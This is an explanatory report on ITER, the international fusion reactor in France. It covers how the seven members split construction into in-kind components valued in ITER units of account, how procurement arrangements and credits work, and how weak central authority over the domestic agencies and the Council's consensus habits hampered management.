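# ITER's in-kind contributions and the management failures of an intergovernmental project

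## What is ITER, and why is it built by seven members?

ITER is a physics and engineering experiment, a fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in the south of France, beside the Cadarache nuclear research centre. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work as a source of energy on earth. The main target in the ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) is 500 megawatts of heat from fusion for 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. That tenfold ratio counts only the heat entering and leaving the fuel, and the plant as a whole needs far more power. Under the draft treaty in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the host has to supply up to 500 megawatts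 for pulsed loads and 120 megawatts of continuous power. Nobody plans to sell electricity from ITER.

According to the ITER Organization, the members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions to France as finished components, systems or buildings rather than as money.

### The machine

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The product weighs slightly less than the original nuclei combined, and the missing mass appears as energy. But nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires temperatures well above a hundred million degrees. Hydrogen that hot is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into ions and electrons. No solid wall can hold it, but a magnetic field can, because its particles are charged. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnet coils whose fields squeeze the plasma and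 keep it off the walls. ITER will eventually run on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more readily than the ordinary kind. Tritium is rare, expensive and radioactive.

The chamber is the vacuum vessel, a double-walled stainless steel container that keeps air and impurities away from the plasma. Its nine sectors fit together like the segments of an orange. Europe made five of them and South Korea four. Once welders have joined them, the vessel will be 19.4 metres across and 11.4 metres high and weigh about 5,200 tonnes, according to the news site 24 Канал in *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The last European sector reached the site only in October 2026, as World Nuclear News reported in *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The vessel will hold the parts that face the plasma: a protective lining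 (the first wall), shield blocks behind it that protect the vessel, and the divertor at the bottom, which takes the highest heat loads.

The magnets sit outside the vessel. Eighteen D-shaped toroidal field coils, two to each sector, loop around the body of the doughnut and weigh about 310 tonnes each. Ring-shaped coils run horizontally around the whole machine and shape the plasma. The central solenoid, a stack of six coils in the central hole, drives an electric current through the plasma. All of these coils are superconducting. Scientific American's *The Problems with ITER and the Fading Dream of Fusion Energy* explains that a bigger and hotter plasma needs stronger fields, which need more current, and in copper coils that current would consume more energy than the fusion released. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but only if liquid helium keeps it at about four degrees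 above absolute zero. Together the toroidal field coils have a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, compared with 370 tonnes for the record-holding magnet in the Atlas experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

The magnets are among the coldest objects on the site, and they stand right next to a steel vessel that will hold one of the hottest, the plasma. A thermal shield, made of actively cooled panels between the vessel and the magnets, intercepts heat that would otherwise radiate into the magnets. The cryostat is a steel chamber around the entire assembly. Workers will pump the air out of it, and the vacuum will insulate the magnets much as a thermos flask insulates coffee.

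These parts have to fit together closely. Before a crane lowers a vessel sector into the assembly pit, workers attach thermal shield panels and two toroidal field coils to it. 24 Канал puts the resulting unit, a sector module, at about 1,100 tonnes, and the crew has to position it to within millimetres. The negotiators' 2006 list divided the work on these modules among all seven members. It assigned the vessel to Europe and South Korea, the thermal shield to South Korea, the coil windings to Europe and Japan, and nearly all of the steel cases around the windings to Japan. Europe, Japan, Russia, China, South Korea and the United States each got a different share of the superconducting cable for the coils. India got the shielding that goes between the vessel's double walls, and it also got the cryostat.

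### From the Geneva summit to the treaty

The collaboration grew out of arms control talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed on almost nothing about weapons, but their joint statement ended with a pledge to develop fusion energy for the benefit of all mankind. That pledge led to a design project shared by the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe. There was also a practical reason to share the work, since, according to Scientific American, neither superpower alone could have built a tokamak large enough to produce net energy.

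The first design was enormous, and its estimated cost had doubled from $5 billion by the mid-1990s. The United States left in 1998, largely because of the expense. A small team then redesigned the machine at half the size and half the cost. The partners completed that version in 2001, and the reactor now under construction is based on it.

Talks on building ITER opened in November 2001 between Canada, Japan, Russia and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which the European Union takes part. China joined in February 2003, the United States returned to the project the same month, and South Korea joined in June. Canada withdrew that December. By then the talks were deadlocked over the site, with Europe proposing Cadarache and Japan proposing Rokkasho. The deadlock lasted until 28 June 2005, when the parties agreed on Cadarache at a ministerial meeting in Moscow.

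Japan received a lot in return for giving way. According to the European Commission, which negotiated for Europe, Euratom and Japan would each put 46 billion yen (€339 million) into a separate programme of joint fusion research in Japan. Japan could have a larger share of the project's staff posts than its tenth of the costs justified. Euratom would also support a Japanese nominee for director-general, the head of the new organization. Under the draft treaty, the members choose the director-general unanimously and no nationality has a claim to the post, so Euratom's promise did not give Japan a right of appointment, although accounts of the bargain sometimes say it did. The first two directors-general, Kaname Ikeda and Osamu Motojima, were both Japanese.

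Europe's most valuable concession was to transfer to Japanese suppliers a part of its own hardware obligations equivalent to about 10% of the construction cost. It won the site partly by agreeing to fund this work in Japanese factories. As a result, in the allocation that the negotiators adopted in 2006, the members' hardware is in a ratio of about four for Europe to two for Japan and one for each of the others, although Japan's share of the costs is no larger than India's or Russia's. The negotiators valued all of the hardware at about 3.02 million ITER units of account, a notional currency, and assigned roughly 16% of it, or some 480,000 units, to Japan. Japan's entire contribution to construction, including cash, was only about 325,000 units, so the difference must count towards Europe's share.

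India joined in December 2005 as the seventh party. The negotiators adopted the final text of the treaty in Tokyo on 1 April 2006, and the seven parties signed it in Paris that November. The treaty runs for 35 years. A member other than the host can withdraw only after the first ten years, and it still owes its contribution to construction.

### Who does what, and who pays

The treaty set up the ITER Organization, an international body with its own legal personality, which this report calls the central organization. It is responsible for the design, assembles the components, and will operate the machine. The director-general is its chief executive, is also responsible for nuclear safety, and serves a five-year term that can be extended once. ITER is a nuclear installation under French law, and the organization must follow French safety rules despite the immunities that international organizations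 usually have. The director-general and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

Domestic agencies, one in each member, buy most of the machine. They have their own staff and budgets and sign their own contracts with industry. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, procured the five European vessel sectors from Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto. Those companies therefore had their contract with Fusion for Energy, not with the central organization that has to fit the sectors into the machine.

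The ITER Council sits above both, and each member has up to four representatives on it. It normally meets in June and November, according to the ITER Organization's *Governance week* (2026). The Council must be unanimous to appoint the director-general, set the total budget or approve any change in how the members divide the costs.

The parties originally agreed that the host would bear half of the construction cost and every other party a tenth. These shares added up to 100% with six parties, but 110% once India was included. The negotiators therefore turned the tenths into elevenths, so that Europe pays five elevenths (45.46%) and each of the other six members pays one eleventh (9.09%). The ITER Organization now gives these shares as 45.6% and 9.1%. The surplus tenth became a contingency, which the members would provide in the same proportions if the Council agreed to it unanimously. The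 shares for the years of operation are 34% for Europe, 13% each for Japan and the United States, and 10% for each of the other four members.

The members had reasons other than saving money for wanting to build components themselves instead of funding a single buyer. Scientific American, writing about 2012, found that established fusion powers such as Russia and Japan wanted their spending to go to their own state laboratories, while India and China wanted their industries to learn advanced techniques. The ITER Organization says the arrangement is meant to prepare each member's scientists and companies for the step after ITER, a prototype power plant. A government that pays a tenth of the bill also gets access to all of the scientific results. These benefits help explain why seven members signed, and why none was eager to hand the purchasing to somebody else.

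### Four plans

The project has worked to a succession of baselines, each setting out the scope, schedule and cost that the Council had approved at the time. The main date in the older baselines was for first plasma, the first time the machine holds an ionised gas.

| Plan | First plasma or start of operation | Operation with deuterium and tritium | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First plasma about 2016, after ten years of construction | No calendar date | 3.58 million ITER units of account, equal to $3.58 billion at January 1989 prices |
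| 2010 (press figures of about 2012) | First plasma late 2020 | Not before 2026 | About $20 billion |
| 2016 | First plasma 2025 | 2035 | No figure in the ITER Organization's comparison of the plans |
| 2024 | Start of research operations 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more than before, with no total |

The earliest dates are uncertain. The negotiators of 2006 fixed only the length of construction, and the year 2016 comes from Scientific American, whose later figures also fill the row for 2010. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade journal, gives 2018 as the original target. The Council took up the plan in the 2024 row gradually. In November 2024 it endorsed the "overall approach" and asked for further work on costs, according to the ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council Meeting* (2024). In June 2025 it reviewed a phased version, whose first phase runs to the end of 2028, according to the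 ITER Organization's *36th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). By the time of the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), the Council was calling it simply Baseline 2024.

The costs in the table can't meaningfully be subtracted from one another, because they measure different things. The 2006 figure is a notional value in 1989 prices, which the members used to divide the work fairly. The $20 billion is a press estimate of the reactor's real cost. The 2024 figure is only an increase, the €5 billion that director-general Pietro Barabaschi gave at a press conference, as Physics World reported in *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The European Court of Auditors expects the new plan to cost the European Union alone another €4.2 billion, Nuclear Engineering International reports. If that were Europe's usual 45% share, the total increase would be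 above €9 billion, so the two figures can hardly cover the same costs. Scientific American warned years earlier that the true cost might never be known, because the members build the machine piecemeal.

The start dates in the 2016 and 2024 plans also need caution, because they refer to different milestones. In the 2016 plan, first plasma meant a brief test with ordinary hydrogen at 100 kiloamperes, less than a hundredth of the 15 megaamperes the machine is designed for. The divertor and shield blocks would not have been in place. *The ITER Project*, a set of slides by ITER's chief scientist (Becoulet, 2024), describes the aim as "any symbolic plasma experiment" at the earliest possible date. Four more stages of assembly and operation would have followed before the machine reached full current in 2033. The 2024 plan drops the separate test. Operation is to begin in 2034 with the divertor,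 shield blocks and a temporary first wall installed, followed by 27 months of research leading up to full current and full magnetic energy in 2036.

ITER's headline date slipped by nine years between the two plans, while full magnetic energy slipped by three and the start of operation with deuterium and tritium by four. The central organization naturally prefers the smaller figures, but they are the better measure here, because those milestones describe the same event in both plans and the headline date does not. The deuterium-tritium date is also the best one for comparison with earlier plans, which shows a longer delay. Around 2012, the first experiments to produce real fusion energy were due in 2026 at the earliest. They are now due in 2039.

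## How does a member pay in components instead of cash?

Each ITER member must supply the components on its list, plus some cash for work that the negotiators left off every member's list. Article 8 of the treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), allows members to contribute in kind, to pay cash into the central organization's budget, and to add further resources of either sort within limits that the ITER Council approves. Contributions in kind include components, equipment, materials, other goods and services, and staff seconded to the central organization. They normally have to come through the member's domestic agency, but a government can send cash directly.

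The amounts are not in Article 8 but in two documents that the negotiators adopted in April 2006. One estimates the value of each phase of the project, and the other divides that value among the members. A companion document allocates the hardware package by package. Changing the overall division requires unanimity, but moving a package from one member to another requires only the consent of the members concerned and the approval of the Council. If the Council can't reach consensus, it votes. Europe has three votes, each other member has one, and six are needed to pass.

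### Values and allocation

The values come from ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001), which predates the treaty and costed the smaller machine on the assumption that the parties would mostly contribute whole systems and components. The negotiators adopted its estimates, adjusting them for packages that several members would share. Besides the 3.02 million units for hardware and its assembly, the construction total includes 477,000 for management, staff and infrastructure, and 80,000 for research and development during construction.

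The negotiators then split the hardware into about 90 packages, according to the European Commission, gave each a value, and assigned it to one or more members. The United States alone got the central solenoid magnet, valued at 39,600 units, and Europe alone got the concrete buildings, the largest item on the list at 323,500 units. Six members share the cable for the toroidal field coils, worth 215,000 units, in portions that range from 7% for China to 25% for Japan. All six members' agencies deliver their cable to winding lines set up by the European and Japanese agencies, so one member's contribution is often raw material for another's.

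Because some work did not suit in-kind contribution, the negotiators agreed that the central organization should buy packages that needed strong design integration or on-site installation. They set aside a common cash fund for these, about 11% of the hardware by value. Among other things, the fund covers the assembly of the machine (50,300 units) and its control system (50,000 units). The negotiators left the vacuum vessel to the members, although it has more interfaces than almost any other part. For some split packages that affected nuclear safety, they added a note that a prime contractor or a consortium should coordinate the pieces.

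The ITER Organization usually says that 90% of contributions are in kind. That is roughly the members' share of the hardware list, with the common fund covering the rest, but the members' hardware makes up only about 75% of the whole construction budget. The European Commission's figure for contributions in kind, more than 80%, includes seconded staff as well as hardware. The proportion changes as work moves from factories to the site. In 2024 the members contributed €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025).

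Under draft resource regulations attached to the negotiators' report, a member can, with the Council's approval, take on extra components and pay less cash, or swap an obligation with another member. It can also give up a component if it pays the central organization enough to buy the item. Some work on the vessel appears to have moved between members. The negotiators gave South Korea 20% of the main vessel by value, and Korean factories have ended up making four of the nine sectors.

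### One package from signature to credit

The negotiators assigned the United States, for example, 16% of the diagnostics, the instruments that measure the plasma, and left the details to the central organization. *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) sets the terms for three items within that share. The first is a set of lasers that measures the plasma's density. The second is a receiver for microwaves from the plasma's electrons, which physicists use to work out the electrons' temperature. The third is a port plug, a large block that closes an opening in the vessel and carries instruments. Together they are worth 4,455 units. Osamu Motojima, then director-general, approved the text in November 2012, more than six years after the allocation.

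A procurement arrangement sets out specifications, quality rules and a schedule, as a purchase contract does, but the central organization does not pay the agency for the component. Signing the arrangement authorises the agency to start buying. In the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*, a member of its project office described the two sides as partners rather than client and supplier. The organization planned about 140 arrangements when that article appeared.

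The domestic agency runs the tender and signs the contract with industry. Under the 2006 procedure, the central organization helps identify suppliers, evaluate their technical proposals and choose the winner, then monitors progress. The agency and the director-general can agree to divide these tasks differently. The agency can hand over technical control of the work, including the power to release payments or stop the job, and remain responsible only for contracting and funding. In exceptional cases, it can supply the money and let the central organization issue the contract. The agencies have done most of the buying. According to the ITER Organization, they had awarded more than 2,800 design or fabrication contracts by the time the central organization had signed nearly 100 arrangements.

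**Manufacture.** The American arrangement divides the work on each instrument into nine phases and the work on the port plug into ten. When the agency reaches a milestone that carries credit, it sends the central organization a request with evidence. If the central organization doesn't reply within 45 days, the request counts as approved. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the agency then has 30 days to submit a recovery plan that both sides accept. An approved request produces a credit note, which records that the member has settled part of its debt but can't be used to pay a supplier.

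The agency bears the risk of loss or damage until the items reach the site. It obtains the export licence, and the central organization obtains the import licence. The site support annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (IAEA, 2007) requires Europe, as host, to pay for the last leg from the port of Marseille or the airport at Marignane. If the central organization isn't ready for a component and gives 60 days' notice, the agency must store it free of charge for the first 60 days. After that, the two sides negotiate reimbursement of the actual storage costs.

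Delivery and preliminary acceptance transfer ownership to the central organization, but much testing remains. Inspectors check the shipment, and engineers test the instruments again at the place where they install them in the port plug, at a special test facility, and finally at the ITER site. American specialists also help with installation and carry out the commissioning. The treaty makes the director-general responsible for the quality and fitness of every component, including those that others bought.

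The warranty is short for a project of this length. The American agency must repair or replace any component that proves defective within two years of preliminary acceptance or before first plasma, whichever comes first, provided the central organization produces reasonable evidence of a manufacturing fault. Under terms like these, a component that passed preliminary acceptance in 2026 would lose its warranty in 2028, six years before research operations are due to begin.

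If an agency can't deliver a component, it and the central organization first look for a recovery plan. If they can't agree on one, the central organization can terminate the arrangement and buy the component itself, and the agency has to cover the actual cost, including administration. A member therefore can't avoid a rising price by paying the agreed value instead of delivering the component.

### What a unit of account is worth

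The negotiators used the ITER unit of account to compare the value of a Korean vessel sector with that of an American magnet without tracking wages, steel prices and exchange rates in seven economies for decades. One unit equals $1,000 at January 1989 prices, and project documents often count in thousands of units (kIUA). A component's value in these units stays fixed unless somebody changes what the member has to supply.

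It is tempting to describe the unit as unconvertible, and for a component's real cost that is close to the truth. But the unit has an official euro rate, because some contributions arrive in cash and the central organization has to count them against the same total. The 2006 rule was to take the euros, remove inflation back to January 1989, and convert the result into dollars of that date. In practice the director-general revises the rate every year using Eurostat's index of consumer prices, a method the Council chose at its first meeting. The calculation for a cash payment is then simple:

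units credited = euros paid ÷ that year's euro rate

According to the ITER Organization, one unit was worth €1,975.41 in 2023 and €2,082.08 in 2024. A payment of €10 million would therefore have earned about 5,062 units of credit in 2023 but only 4,803 a year later. At the 2024 rate, a member would have had to pay about €9.3 million in cash to earn the 4,455 units assigned to the American diagnostics package. The American agency's suppliers may have charged more or less than that.

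The same caution applies to the project as a whole. In *Money talks*, Dulon (2011) reported on a seminar where Hans Spoor, the central organization's head of finance, converted the construction ceiling that the members had by then agreed, 4.7 million units, to €7.3 billion at the 2010 rate of €1,552.24 per unit. At the 2024 rate, the same ceiling comes to about €9.8 billion. The euro figure can grow without any change to the machine because the rate follows the price of European consumer goods, which have little in common with superconducting cable or forged steel.

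Europe expected to spend about twice what its share was officially worth. Its 45.46% share of Spoor's €7.3 billion would be about €3.3 billion, but in March 2010 Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency, estimated that construction would cost Europe €7.2 billion in 2008 prices, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending Decision 2007/198/Euratom* (2013). The price years differ slightly, and the agency's estimate may include expenses that earn no credit, such as its own running costs.

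Calculating the true total would require the actual spending of all seven members, converted at actual exchange rates. The ITER Organization says fabrication costs vary by country, and it has estimated a total of about €13 billion, assuming that every part came from European factories. That is roughly double the €6.6 billion then expected for Europe. Dividing the €6.6 billion by Europe's 45% share gives nearly €15 billion, so the estimate is rough even on its own assumption, and factories in China, India or the United States don't charge European prices.

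### Who draws the component

The central organization supplies more of the design in some arrangements than in others. It supplies the least when it provides a functional specification, which sets out what a component must do, what space it can occupy and where it must connect. The agency and its suppliers then work out how to build it. It supplies the most when it provides build-to-print drawings, which are complete enough for a factory to reproduce the part. In intermediate cases, it supplies a partly developed design and the agency finishes it.

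The American diagnostics are nearer the functional end. The agency is responsible for their "design, manufacture and supply", and for the port plug it must also integrate three diagnostic systems, including a European camera system. In every arrangement, the central organization keeps control of the overall design and the technical requirements under the 2006 procedure, so a domestic agency can design a part without having final control over the space around it.

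The level of design largely determines who pays for a mistake. If an agency designed its own component and can't meet the specification, it fails an acceptance test, receives no credit for that milestone, and has to correct the design with its own money. In build-to-print work, a part that matches its drawings has no manufacturing fault, so the warranty doesn't help the central organization if the drawings were wrong. The central organization has to ask the agency for a change, and the agency can then ask for compensation.

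Responsibility for errors is hardest to settle in partly developed designs, because both sides contributed to them. The agency's engineers can blame the concept, while engineers in France can blame how the agency completed it. The American arrangement has no separate rule in its main text for apportioning such errors, but under a general clause neither side is liable for the other's defaults except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. This keeps lawyers out of a partnership between governments, although the party that made a mistake often won't pay for the damage.

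### When a component costs more than its credit

In a hypothetical example, a member other than Europe owes the project a component with an agreed value of 100 units. Its agency holds a tender, the factory has trouble with the welding, and the final bill, converted at the official rate, comes to 160 units.

If a component costs the member 160 units to build but the central organization credits it at 100, the member's own taxpayers cover the other 60, and no other government owes more. If the component costs only 70, the member keeps the difference and still receives 100 units of credit. For a European component, any cost above the credited value would come out of Fusion for Energy's budget. Fusion for Energy's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists expected revenue of just over €1 billion, including about €845 million from Euratom and €170 million from France, the host state.

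The other members can see how much credit a member has received for its components, but not what it spent on them. In its annual report for 2024, the ITER Organization (2025) lists cumulative contributions in kind of 357,598 units for Japan, 174,171 for South Korea, 132,995 for Russia and 110,427 for the United States, out of 1,806,956 for all seven members. South Korea and the United States have the same formal share of construction, but South Korea has been credited with more hardware so far. The list doesn't show which of the two has spent more.

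Suppose the central organization orders a modification halfway through manufacture, raising the bill from 160 to 190. Under the draft regulations of 2006, the member could seek relief only if the Council had approved the design change and the extra cost exceeded a cumulative threshold set by the Council. The member also had to prove the cost and show that it couldn't accommodate the change in some other way. If it failed, it would bear the whole bill and still get only 100 units.

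If the member succeeds, the central organization values the change in units of account, which may differ from what the factory charges. Suppose it values a modification that cost 30 units at 20. The draft left the form of compensation to the Council, which could offset the 20 units against a change that made another of the same member's components cheaper. It could also let the member pay 20 units less in cash and ask all seven members to cover the shortfall in the usual proportions. Europe would then contribute about 9.1 units and each of the others about 1.8, including the member whose cash payment was reduced.

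| Invented case | Cost to build | Credit | Member's cost above the agreed 100 | Cost to the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component costs what the list assumed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory overrun | 160 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Overrun and ordered change, no relief | 190 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Overrun and ordered change, 20 units of relief shared by all | 190 | 120 | about 72 | about 18 |

Even in the last case the member pays most of the excess, because it still covers the original overrun of 60 and the part of the modification that the central organization did not recognise. The other six governments must now pay too, so they have a reason to resist changes they would otherwise have ignored. The negotiators named a payer in advance for only one kind of change. If France tightens its regulations after the first licence application and this materially raises construction costs, Europe bears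 the increase, except where the new rules follow international standards.

### Seven budgets and no total

This system gives each member's agency a strong reason to manage its contracts carefully. The member keeps the savings if it finds a cheaper supplier, but it can't charge its partners for the extra cost if a factory runs into trouble.

Problems arise when one member's spending affects another's costs. Suppose the agency making a support bracket could spend 10 units more on precision and save the agency making the neighbouring pipe 40 units of rework. The project would be 30 units better off, but the first agency would have to find the money in its own budget, and it would receive no extra credit unless the central organization turned the improvement into a formal change. An honest and competent agency could still decline, because its government gave it money to deliver a bracket that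 meets the agreed specification.

A member that delivers a component late also bears only part of the cost of the delay. It pays for the extra months at its own factory, but all seven members fund the central organization's staff and assembly contractors, who still have to be paid while work at the site is delayed. The late member pays only its usual share of that cost. The main text of the American arrangement sets no payment for late delivery, only the recovery plan and, eventually, termination. The agency also waits longer for its credit, but that credit isn't money. If the central organization instead keeps a finished component waiting for more than 60 days, the agency is entitled to seek its storage costs.

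The negotiators foresaw the need to monitor progress across all the members, so they required an earned value system. In this standard method, managers give each piece of work a planned value and count that value as earned when the work is finished. Such a system normally compares the work scheduled, the work done and the money spent, but the 2006 text mentions only the first two for ITER, both measured in the project's own units. Likewise, under the draft regulations, the director-general's annual resource estimates give the members' components as earned value and actual expenditure only for the central organization's cash.

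These figures could show a manager in France that a magnet was 80% complete against a plan of 90%, but not whether it had cost its member half the expected price or three times as much. Pietro Barabaschi, the current director-general, writes in his foreword to the 2024 accounts that a new dashboard gives stakeholders monthly indices of schedule and cost. However, a cost index can only be as complete as the spending data behind it, and Article 8 does not oblige members to share what their suppliers charge.

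The Council's ceiling of 4.7 million units had the same limitation. It capped the agreed value of the members' contributions and, through the budget, restrained the central organization's spending. A domestic agency that paid double for its component would still earn the original credit and stay within the ceiling. Each government could decide how much more to give its own agency, but neither the Council nor the director-general had the authority to limit the seven members' total spending.

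## Who could decide when a component had to change?

Before 2015, nobody at ITER could order a change to a component and be sure that the factory would carry it out. The director-general controlled the overall design, but a domestic agency held the contract with the factory and a government paid for the work. Other agencies often had a say because their components had to fit against the changed one.

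### The director-general and the agencies

The director-general has wide formal powers. Under Article 7 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, he or she appoints and directs the staff, obtains the permits, is responsible for safety, and monitors the annual programmes for timing, results and quality. The negotiators' 2006 report, which the European Commission published with the draft treaty, also put the central organization in charge of managing changes to the machine's configuration. The organization was to have "the means necessary" to take final responsibility for quality.

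But these powers apply only within the central organization. The main text of the treaty covers the domestic agencies in a single paragraph, which describes each of them only as a legal entity through which a member provides its contributions. It doesn't oblige them to follow the director-general's orders. His technical authority over a component came from the procurement arrangement, which the agency also had to sign, so he had to negotiate that authority one package at a time with the agencies that would be subject to it.

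An agency also had its own superiors, so a costly request from France could face a second round of committee decisions at Fusion for Energy in Barcelona. The voting rules that Fusion for Energy (2009) adopted for its governing board divided 70 votes among its members and required 47 for a two-thirds majority. The consultancy Ernst & Young, in a study for the European Parliament, called the agency's decision-making "cumbersome" and "ill-adapted", according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

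### Answering to the nuclear regulator

French law treats the whole ITER plant as one nuclear installation, however many countries build it. Nobody can judge from a single vessel sector whether the finished vessel will contain its tritium after an earthquake, so the regulator needs one operator to answer for the whole plant. The central organization is that operator, while the domestic agencies only supply parts.

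Safety requirements reach the factory through a chain of contracts. The central organization writes them into the procurement arrangement, the agency repeats them in its contract with the supplier, and the supplier answers to the agency. The treaty provides for field teams of central staff, stationed in each member's territory to check the work, but these teams need the consent of the member concerned and the approval of the Council.

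The central organization could reject a component that broke the rules, but it could not instruct the welders to change their work, and a rejection left the machine without a part. It also carried the legal risk largely alone, because under Article 15 membership does not make a government liable for what the organization does. If compensation for an accident exceeded the organization's funds and insurance, the members would have to agree unanimously to increase the budget.

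Reviewers at the US Department of Energy found that the American project office had underestimated how hard it would be to satisfy the French regulator on earthquakes, safety and tritium, according to *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*, a page from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM. They also doubted that the staff at Cadarache had enough project management expertise to integrate so many components from so many countries.

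### What the Council could settle by vote

When the central organization and an agency couldn't agree, the Council was the only body above both. The treaty requires different degrees of agreement for different decisions.

| Decision | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Appointing or replacing the director-general, the main management structure, the total budget, the cost shares | Unanimity |
| Changes to the approved technical documents, the annual budget, senior appointments | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |
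| Moving a package between members without changing the cost shares | Consent of the members concerned, then consensus or a weighted vote |
| Compliance with French safety and licensing law | Consensus or a weighted vote, plus Europe's agreement |

The technical documents matter most for components. The treaty fixes the general design by reference to the final report on ITER's engineering design, and it lets the Council adopt supplementary documents as the design develops. The Council makes major changes official this way, and it doesn't need unanimity. Europe has three of the nine votes and a change needs six, so Europe and any three partners can pass one, and so can the other six members against Europe. Europe and one partner can block a change, as can any four of the other members. No member can block one alone, except Europe, which has a veto on matters of French safety law.

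The Council could outvote a member on whether the machine needed a new part, but a single government could still refuse to increase the budget to pay for it.

The procedure was also slow, with only two regular meetings a year. The draft rules of 2006 required members to request an agenda item 30 days before a meeting and the secretary to send out the papers 21 days before. A member or the director-general could ask for an extraordinary session. The chair could also seek a decision in writing within 30 days, but any member's objection would block it.

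The treaty has no court for disputes between the central organization and a member. The two sides first consult each other, and either can then ask the Council's chair to mediate. The chair must convene a meeting within 30 days, conclude it within another 60, and report with a recommendation. If one side rejects the recommendation, the dispute can go to arbitration only with both sides' agreement.

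### How one agency could stop a decision

In 2015 the Council's chair, Robert Iotti, said in *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* that the director-general was in theory responsible for everything but had no power to control the agencies' work. He also said there was no effective management structure for arbitrating disputes. Any domestic agency could in effect block the director-general's decisions. Iotti called the project "a loose collaboration of competing interests" and concluded that nobody was really managing it.

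Under the ITER Council's voting rules, no single member can block a technical decision. But the assessors who reviewed ITER's management in 2013 found that the Council acted only on unanimous decisions, so one delegate's objection was enough to block one. An agency could therefore stop a decision by persuading its own government to object. Science (2014) reported that when conflicts arose, the agencies sometimes went around the central management and put pressure on it through their countries' delegates to the Council.

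The members may have had a practical reason for avoiding votes. A government that lost a vote would still have to build the component in its own factories with its own money, and the main text of the treaty has no penalty for building it slowly. Under consensus, the member who had to do the work had at least agreed to it.

The central organization was not fully independent of the members either. Each member supplied one deputy director-general, who ran a large technical or administrative department. Osamu Motojima, the director-general at the time, called the deputies "an essential communication link" with the domestic agencies, according to the ITER Organization's *Council takes important technical and managerial decisions*. His successor, Bernard Bigot, told *Nature* in 2015 that the arrangement was a fault in the design, because the deputies also officially represented their countries.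 This dual role would have made it difficult for them to follow the treaty's ban on taking instructions from governments.

In Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified people to key posts regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had that freedom but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. The treaty partly supports both men. The director-general appoints the staff, but for senior posts he can only propose candidates to the Council, and he has to take account of how posts are distributed among the members. By December 2013, according to his slides (Motojima 2013), Motojima was asking the Council for "more authority and flexibility".

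Iotti didn't think the model itself was wrong. He said such a project needs to start with a complete design, strong systems engineering, an experienced organization, a cost estimate backed by industry, and somebody in charge. ITER had begun without many of these. The treaty's preamble calls the design "detailed, complete and fully integrated", yet more than seven years after the members signed, IFPiLM's page reported that the American reviewers considered it only 55% complete. With a finished design, the central organization would have had far fewer changes to request, and its weak authority would have mattered less. Iotti had chaired the Council since the start of 2014, so he was also criticizing the body he led.

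### Two makers for one vessel

Europe was originally to make seven of the vacuum vessel's sectors and South Korea two, a division Bigot still described in 2015. India supplied the shielding inside the walls, and Russia and South Korea supplied the ports, the openings that factories weld onto the sectors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the four members' parts had to fit together with millimetre precision.

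South Korea signed its procurement arrangement for vacuum vessel sectors in November 2008. The ITER Organization's *Korea completes first vacuum vessel sector* suggests that the central organization finished the build-to-print drawings around 2010, so South Korea apparently committed to the sectors before the drawings were complete.

Two manufacturers working from the same drawings may, for instance, weld the plates in a different order, and the heat will then distort the steel differently. Each therefore has to prove that its own process works, partly by building mock-ups, and the project pays for this qualification work twice. Bigot also pointed out that the two contractors had adopted different tolerances, the margins within which a finished part may depart from its drawing. Two neighbouring sectors could each pass inspection and still leave an awkward gap where they meet. The central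 organization would have to close that gap, although neither manufacturer worked for the organization. Years later, the project found defects in delivered sectors.

Changing a vacuum vessel sector became more expensive as manufacturing advanced. Hyundai Heavy Industries, the Korean contractor, started cutting steel plates 60 millimetres thick in October 2012. It then pressed, heat-treated, machined and welded them, and drilled hundreds of holes that took 11 hours each, as the ITER Organization's *4th Korean vacuum vessel sector delivered* (2024) describes. A change to anything attached to the vessel could force a factory to repeat several of these steps, and any modification affected other components. Bigot described an "almost endless to-and-fro" between the central organization, the members and the suppliers, which he said had already cost tens of millions of euros.

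In 2015 Bigot thought it was too late and too expensive to reverse the decision on how to make the vessel. But a 2016 agreement transferred responsibility for two sectors from Europe to South Korea, so that Europe now supplies five and South Korea four, according to Newswise's *South Korea completes delivery of ITER vacuum vessel sectors*. Hyundai received a $101.6 million order for sectors 7 and 8, as Maritime Professional's *Hyundai to Build ITER Vacuum Vessel* (2016) reported. The central organization signed this contract itself, under what it calls a delegation agreement. The fourth Korean sector arrived in November 2024, shortly after the first European one, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*.

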